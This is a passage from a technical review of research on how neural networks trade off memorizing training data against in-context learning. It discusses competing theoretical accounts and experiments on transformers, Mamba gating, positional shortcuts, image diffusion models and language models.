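Many findings are consistent with every account. In the fits of Wurgaft and colleagues, the exponent $b$ falls exponentially as the MLP gets wider, so wider networks have a weaker penalty on complexity and memorize more. The kinetic and capacity accounts also predict more memorization in wider networks, and all three accounts predict more in-context learning at larger $K$. The width result is the weakest support for the Bayesian formula, which does not predict how $b$ depends on width, so that dependence has to be found by refitting.

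The formula has more trouble explaining differences between random seeds. It assigns one weight to each combination of $t$ and $K$, so near the boundary every network should be in a similar intermediate state. The split between seeds that memorize and seeds that generalize contradicts this. One could instead read the probabilities as the share of runs that end up in each solution, which suits Carroll and colleagues' version because it assigns probabilities to regions of weight space. But training should then start with the simple solution and move to the complex one. In Nguyen and Reddy's experiment, the memorizing runs near the threshold never learned in context, even though they had the same data and architecture as the runs that did.

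Their task poses a second problem because copying and memorizing reach the same loss on it, so $\Delta L$ is zero and only the complexity term of the formula remains. A table of 5,000 random items is far longer than a short program for finding a match, so by the formula the network should learn in context at 5,000 items and continue to do so. In the experiments, however, it memorizes when there are fewer than about 10,000 items. Wurgaft and colleagues used a version of this task that adds fresh noise to each appearance of an item. The noise gives the memorizing predictor an advantage, so their good fit does not test the case where the losses are equal.

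The best defense of the simplicity explanation is that program length is the wrong measure of simplicity. Storing a few thousand labels may be easy for an MLP, and exact matching may be hard for an attention head, regardless of the length of the program for each. Wurgaft and colleagues call the link between program length and difficulty for a transformer a crucial limitation, and the coefficient used by Carroll and colleagues depends on the architecture. A better measure would still have to explain the effects of changes that alter only speed. Balancing the labels in each prompt made in-context learning much rarer in Nguyen and Reddy's networks, although the copying rule stayed the same and was just as accurate. Lengthening the prompt raised the threshold as $N^{1.41}$, although the copying rule is no more complex with 200 items than with 100. The kinetic theory predicted that exponent from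 separate measurements, but no theory of simplicity has derived it.

The kinetic account is also incomplete. It explains which solution wins by how long each takes to form, but in several tasks those times have to be measured. Simplicity may make a solution fast, and if so, the two accounts answer different questions. The topic model is the clearest example, because the counting rule comes first as a result of having $V^2$ numbers to learn, compared with $KV$ for the table of topics. Wurgaft and colleagues see their formula as describing the forces behind the competition, and leave its mechanism to work on circuits and gradient descent. Gautam Reddy co-wrote both their paper and the main kinetic one.

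The theory of Turnbull and Simon can also be put in terms of speed. When gradient descent trains a network with fixed features on squared error, each component $k$ of the target has its own rate $r_k$, and the share of it that the network has learned by time $t$ is

$$1 - e^{-r_k t}.$$

Low-degree components have the highest rates. If a third-degree component has a rate of 1 and a seventh-degree component has a rate of 0.001, the first is 99% learned at $t = 4.6$ and the second at $t = 4{,}600$. The general rule appears first because it is learned faster, as in the race explanation.

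But no component in this equation affects another, so speeding up the seventh-degree term would make memorization appear earlier without weakening the signal for the third-degree term. With gradient suppression, faster memorization can prevent the induction circuit from forming. Speeding up memorization and checking whether the network still passes through a period of in-context learning would therefore directly distinguish the two explanations. When Singh and colleagues let their network complete its memorizing circuit first and then trained it on ordinary data, in-context learning did not appear, as suppression predicts.

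That network also contained distinct parts, since restoring an earlier first layer brought in-context learning back. There is no reason to expect this from a smooth sum of polynomial terms. Evidence for separate circuits comes mainly from tasks that require finding a match, while evidence for a low-degree approximation comes from regression, where a sum over all examples gives a good answer. Turnbull and Simon expect their explanation to apply more widely but have not shown that it does.

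The two pictures do meet at the start of training. While the match strength $\beta$ in Nguyen and Reddy's model is small, $e^{\beta x_j\cdot x_q}$ is close to $1 + \beta\,x_j\cdot x_q$, and the score of the attention head is approximately

$$\frac{w}{N}\sum_{j}\ell_j + \frac{w\beta}{N}\sum_{j}\ell_j\,(x_j\cdot x_q).$$

The second sum is the third-degree term that nearly solves the regression task, with labels in place of outputs. But in the item-label task with $N = 100$, the query's own copy contributes 1 to the sum, while overlaps with the other 99 items add noise with a standard deviation of about 1.25. The network has to sharpen its attention to suppress that noise. This requires a rule of much higher degree and leads to the self-reinforcing growth that makes the onset sudden.

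## Evidence from other architectures, generative models and language models

The evidence for the kinetic account comes mostly from small transformers trained on artificial tasks. Researchers have since found similar competitions in networks without attention, image generators and language models, and in tasks where the shortcut is a position instead of a stored label. The work on networks without attention is closest to the original claim.

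### A gate that delays copying

A transformer can access every earlier token, but a state space model processes its input one token at a time and keeps only a fixed-size summary. In most recent versions, such as the Mamba family, a gate shrinks the old summary at each step, so information about distant tokens fades. These models are worse than transformers at retrieving information from the prompt, and a common explanation is that the summary is too small. Tong, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Importance of Gating* that they can fail even when the summary is large enough, because a strong gate at the start of training lets memorization develop faster than retrieval.

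Their task is a noisy version of the item-label task. The $K$ items have fixed labels, but each label in a prompt flips with probability $\varepsilon$, and the correct answer is the label in the prompt. A network that has memorized the usual labels is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so only copying from the prompt gives perfect accuracy.

The theory describes a one-layer model with a gate of strength $g$. An item that stands $\Delta$ tokens before the query survives in the summary with weight $\alpha = e^{-g\Delta}$. If $u$ is the strength with which the model has memorized the item's label and $v$ is its copy strength, the score for the correct answer is

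$$z = \pm(1+\alpha)\,u + \alpha v,$$

with a plus sign if the prompt shows the usual label and a minus sign if it shows the flipped one. Both strengths start at zero, and the two parts of the score first grow at the rates

$$\frac{(1+\alpha)^2(1-2\varepsilon)}{2K}\ \text{(memorizing)},\qquad \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\ \text{(copying)}.$$

Only the first rate contains $K$, because each item has its own $u$, which learns only when that item is the query, while all items share one $v$. Copying therefore starts ahead when

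$$K > \frac{(1-2\varepsilon)(1+\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this takes about 7 items if $\alpha = 0.5$, 97 if $\alpha = 0.1$ and 8,200 if $\alpha = 0.01$. As with the kinetic threshold, more items favour copying and a weaker match favours memorizing. But the inequality determines only which strategy leads at the start, not which one wins.

If memorization leads, the model reaches a plateau at an accuracy of $1-\varepsilon$. The signal that trains the copy strength has then fallen from $\alpha/2$ to $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\alpha$, or from $0.5\alpha$ to $0.18\alpha$ when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The flipped labels keep it above zero, so copying eventually takes over. If $\alpha_0$ is the initial value of $\alpha$, the time this takes grows as

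$$T \propto \frac{1}{\alpha_0\log(1/\alpha_0)}.$$

With $g = 1$, doubling the distance to the matching item from 5 tokens to 10 makes the escape take about 74 times as long. Most of this delay occurs because the match is fainter, since gradient suppression accounts for only a factor of about three. If no labels flipped, suppression would be complete and the model might never escape. The derivation assumes that memorization is finished before copying begins and omits a smaller term in the growth of $\alpha$.

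Tong and colleagues then trained a 24-layer Mamba-2 network on a dictionary of 10,000 pairs of keys and values, each eight tokens long. Each prompt held up to 512 pairs, with each value token altered with probability 0.1, and the queries tested pairs at the beginning, where the gate interferes most. Memorizing the dictionary gives a fully correct value $0.9^8 \approx 43\%$ of the time. Networks that started with a weak gate soon passed this level and learned to copy. The stronger the initial gate, the longer this took, and with Mamba's default setting the typical run had still not passed the memorization level after 100,000 steps.

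This is good evidence that speed matters. The gate is trainable, so every network in the comparison could represent the same solutions. The networks with weak gates found the copying solution, and a shortage of memory cannot explain why the others did not. The measured times support the formula less strongly. They grew roughly in proportion to $e^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the amount added to the logarithm of every gate strength. Tong and colleagues take this as plausible agreement, but by the definition of $\alpha$ the escape time should grow exponentially with $e^{\lambda}$, which is much faster. The experiment also kept the dictionary size fixed, so it did not locate a threshold in $K$.

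A weak gate makes copying easy to learn but harder to extend to longer prompts. Without any fading, all $N-1$ irrelevant items remain in the summary and add noise. For random items with $d$ components, the error rate is about

$$\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{\frac{d}{N-1}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $d = 128$, this gives 16% for 129 items and 36% for 1,024. A gate of strength $g$ limits the noise to roughly the last $1/g$ items, so accuracy no longer depends on the length of the prompt. In exchange, the model can retrieve an item only within a distance of about $(1/g)\log(dg)$.

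Experiments showed both sides of this trade-off. In a version of the dictionary task with queries about the last pairs in the prompt, networks with stronger gates performed better when prompts grew from 512 pairs to as many as 2,048. In another task, the network had to choose a logical rule from the prompt and give its name. Most names stayed the same throughout training, so the network could memorize them. Strong gates prolonged the memorization period, while networks with very weak gates never fully memorized the names, as one would expect if early copying had removed the error that drives memorization. Among networks trained to retrieve names from lists of up to 8 rules, those with strong gates could still choose correctly from 128, unlike those with weak gates.

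The trade-off was less clear in a realistic setting. Tong and colleagues changed the gates of a pretrained Mamba model with 1.5 billion parameters before fine-tuning it to call software tools listed in the prompt. Weaker gates made the model moderately more accurate and less likely to call a tool that was not on the list, but did not affect how well it handled longer lists. The test did not measure how fast the model memorized, so it is better evidence that the gate matters in practice than that memorization and induction race each other.

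### A shortcut based on position

A network can also learn to find the answer by its position instead of learning an induction circuit. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, studied sequences in which a special trigger token appears twice and the network must repeat the token that followed it the first time. In each training sequence, $s$ filler tokens come before the first trigger and another $s$ come between the answer and the second trigger. The answer is therefore at position $s+2$ and the second trigger at position $2s+3$, so the network can work out where the answer is from the second trigger's position alone. This shortcut always works in training but fails when the two gaps differ.

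The researchers prove which solution a one-layer transformer learns from two gradient steps. All weights start at zero. The first step changes the matrix that produces the output, and the second changes the matrix that directs attention. The network does not have to learn to look up the previous token, because each token's vector already identifies the token before it.

After these steps, the attention matrix contains both solutions. Let $q_s$ be the proportion of training sequences with gap $s$. The positional solution needs a separate link for each gap, and its strength is roughly proportional to $q_s/s$. The division by $s$ comes from the dilution of untrained attention in longer sequences. The induction solution works for every gap and collects the signal from all of them, but with $n$ possible triggers it must divide this signal among $n$ links. What matters is therefore the ratio

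$$R = \frac{\max_s\, q_s/s}{\sum_s q_s/s}.$$

The network generalizes to unequal gaps if $R$ is below a threshold of order $1/n$, and fails on some of them if $R$ is above another threshold of the same order.

$R$ is 1 with a single gap, 0.27 with gaps from 3 to 8 in equal proportions, and 0.20 with gaps from 10 to 15, so longer gaps help even when the number of different gaps stays the same. In an example with two triggers, a network trained only on gaps of 3 mainly learned to attend from position 9 to position 5, while one trained on gaps from 3 to 8 mainly learned to attend to the token after the trigger.

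Varying the gaps more weakens the positional shortcut, much as adding items slows memorization. Adding triggers has the opposite effect, because this model has to learn its matching rule one trigger at a time. Nguyen and Reddy's model uses one match strength for all items, so adding items does not divide the signal.

The proof shows only which solution is stronger after two large gradient steps, before one solution's success has had time to remove the error that trains the other. Kawata and colleagues also trained a three-layer transformer in the ordinary way, with all weights learning together. More varied gaps again improved accuracy on unequal gaps, although the transition was less sharp. This suggests that an early advantage often lasts, but the experiment did not measure gradient suppression.

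### Rules and copies in image generators

Image-generating models can learn a general rule or reproduce their training data, and researchers can time both. No induction circuit is involved, because these models have no labelled examples in a prompt to match. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, trained diffusion models on images of 6 × 6 black or white pixels. The pixels were divided into equal-sized groups, each of which had to satisfy a parity rule, which fixes whether the number of pixels of one colour is even or odd. The rule time was the step at which more than 90% of generated images obeyed the rule. The memorization time was the step at which more than 10% were exact copies of training images.

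The two times depended on different things. With 4,096 training images, learning the rule took roughly 1,000 steps for groups of two pixels, 10,000 for groups of three and 100,000 for groups of four. For groups of two or three, the rule time was practically the same whether there were 1,024 images or 65,536. The memorization time hardly depended on the rule but grew with the number of images, $K$, approximately as

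$$t_{\mathrm{mem}} \approx 35\,K^{1.14}.$$

This gives about 95,000 steps for 1,024 images and 460,000 for 4,096. For groups of three pixels, the model therefore stops producing valid new images about five times later with four times the data. Transformers that generated the same images pixel by pixel showed a similar pattern, with $t_{\mathrm{mem}} \approx 2.1\,K^{0.97}$, but they memorized much sooner, after about 6,700 steps for 4,096 images.

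For groups of six pixels, the order of the two times seemed to determine whether the model learned the rule. With 1,024 or 2,048 images, memorization came first and the model did not learn the rule, but it did learn it with about 4,000 to 16,000 images. This resembles the diversity threshold in the item-label task, where the time to form the general solution also hardly depends on $K$. Both memorization exponents are close to 1, compared with 0.7 for Nguyen and Reddy's MLP.

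There is less evidence that learning the rule slows memorization, which began at about the same time whether or not the model had learned the rule. This may be because the rule explains only a small part of an image. In groups of three, it determines the last pixel from the other two, so it cannot predict 24 of the 36 pixels, which leaves plenty of error for memorization to reduce. By contrast, a working induction circuit can answer every query in the item-label task.

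The models may have learned a short list of allowed patterns instead of the parity rule itself. A group of three pixels has only four valid patterns, and a group of six has 32. Wang and colleagues found that new valid images consisted mostly of groups that had appeared in training, in new combinations. If the models did learn such a list, the race was between memorizing small pieces and memorizing whole images.

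### New facts in language models

Among language models, the closest parallel to a comparison of learning speeds is *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026). The researchers continued training Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of openly released language models, while mixing in sentences about eight entities with made-up names. The entities formed a hidden family tree, in which close relatives shared more properties. One entity also had a property that the training text never mentioned for its closest relative. To test whether the model extended the property to this relative, the researchers compared the property's probability with that of properties belonging to more distant entities.

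Induction here has its everyday meaning, reasoning from one case to similar ones. It is unrelated to induction heads, and the test does not require the model to copy from the prompt.

The models generalized along the tree, but larger ones did so less when all received the same data. In the Pythia family, which ranged from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, larger models memorized the stated facts faster and showed a weaker preference for the close relative during the first 1,000 steps. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a model that can quickly store each fact gains less from representing what the entities have in common. It may be easier for a smaller model to learn the categories.

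Gradient suppression could produce this pattern, but the experiment does not isolate it. The researchers varied model size rather than memorization speed alone, and each model kept the learning rate of its original training run. The effect of size also differs across settings. In the image generators and in Song and Ye's modular division task, larger networks learned both the general rule and the individual examples faster. Sobotka and colleagues acknowledge that larger language models may simply need more data before they generalize along the tree.

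### Giving induction heads a head start

A more direct way to study the race in language models is to make induction heads available from the first step. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) did this with a 127-million-parameter transformer in *What Survives the Reset*. They trained a "donor" model on up to 100 million words of text, reset its token embeddings and output layer, and then trained it again on different English text. The reset removed what those layers had stored about particular tokens but left the attention heads and MLPs in place.

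After 10 million words of the second training, the best English donor had a 45% lower perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) than a model that started from random weights. The advantage shrank as the randomly initialized model formed its own induction heads, between about 15 and 30 million words. After 300 million words, the advantage was about 1%, within the variation between runs.

To find out whether the circuit caused the early advantage, the researchers transplanted parts of the donor into a random model and measured the effect after 30 million words:

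| Starting weights | Share of the donor's advantage |
|---|---|
| First layer only | 14% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% |
| First layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 79% |
| Circuit built by hand | 102% |
| Donor with the circuit replaced by random weights | 6% |

The hand-built circuit used measurements of how the donor's circuit worked but none of its weights, so it contained no knowledge of English. Its success is strong evidence that most of the early benefit came from having a working induction circuit.

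The experiment is less informative about competition. If an early circuit strongly suppressed the learning of stored associations, a model with a head start might later fall behind. Fittschen and colleagues saw no such disadvantage in perplexity after 300 million words, but they did not measure memorization separately, and an average over all tokens could obscure a small loss of stored knowledge. A lasting conflict is also less likely in ordinary text than in the item-label task, since many words do not repeat anything in the prompt and the model can predict them only from what it has stored.

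### Holding one strategy back

Other researchers have weakened induction heads instead. *Patterning* (2026), by Wang and Murfet, reports that changing the weight of selected tokens in the loss can speed up the formation of induction heads in a small language model or almost prevent it. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), Şahin, Feucht and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters and left a token out of the loss whenever the model could have predicted it by copying the continuation of an earlier matching pair. This removed about 32% of the tokens, and the number of heads with a strong induction pattern fell from 12 of 128 to 1. After 5,000 steps, the model correctly continued a repeated random sequence 13% of the time, compared with 94% after ordinary training. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect.

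The weakened model was still good at tasks that require an answer from outside the prompt, such as naming a country's capital after a few examples. When the examples never contained the right answer, it averaged 22.1% accuracy over 34 tasks, against 15.1% for the ordinary model. The ordinary model may have lost points by copying wrong answers from the examples, and the two models acquired the ability at about the same time, so the gap does not necessarily mean that stored knowledge benefits from the absence of copying. Şahin and colleagues do not report how fast either model memorized, so the result does not show whether copying had been slowing memorization.

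In an older experiment, *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) intervened on memorization by training language models on mostly unique text plus a small portion repeated many times. At the most harmful number of repetitions, a model with 3% repeated data copied text only as well as a model a third of its size, although its general loss was no worse than that of a model 15% smaller. Its induction heads also matched earlier tokens less well.

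Memorization therefore coincided with damage to the induction circuit, but gradient suppression probably did not cause it. Even if the model had perfectly memorized the repeated text, it could still have learned copying from its errors on the other 97% of its training data. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that memorizing the repeated text used up much of the model's capacity. Their result suggests that memorization can harm a general mechanism without winning a race against it.

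### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured both how fast a large language model memorizes and how fast it forms induction circuits while changing only one of those speeds. Fittschen and colleagues gave the circuit a head start but did not measure the speed of memorization. Sobotka and colleagues did measure it, but without changing the circuit.

Combining their methods would provide a direct test. Researchers could add invented facts to the training text of two models, one of which starts with a hand-built induction circuit, and track how fast each model learns them. If gradient suppression occurs, the model with the circuit should store a fact more slowly than the other model when the fact appears several times in each document, because it can copy the fact after the first mention. The circuit should make little difference for facts that appear only once per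 document, since there is nothing to copy.

Such a test would also need a reliable measure of memorization. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) compared several measures in models trained on artificial languages, at the point where the models predicted new strings best. For one language, a measure based on a fixed cutoff classified no strings as memorized, while measures that also accounted for how predictable each string was classified nearly all of them as memorized. A study that relied on a single cutoff could therefore be wrong about whether memorization or induction came first.
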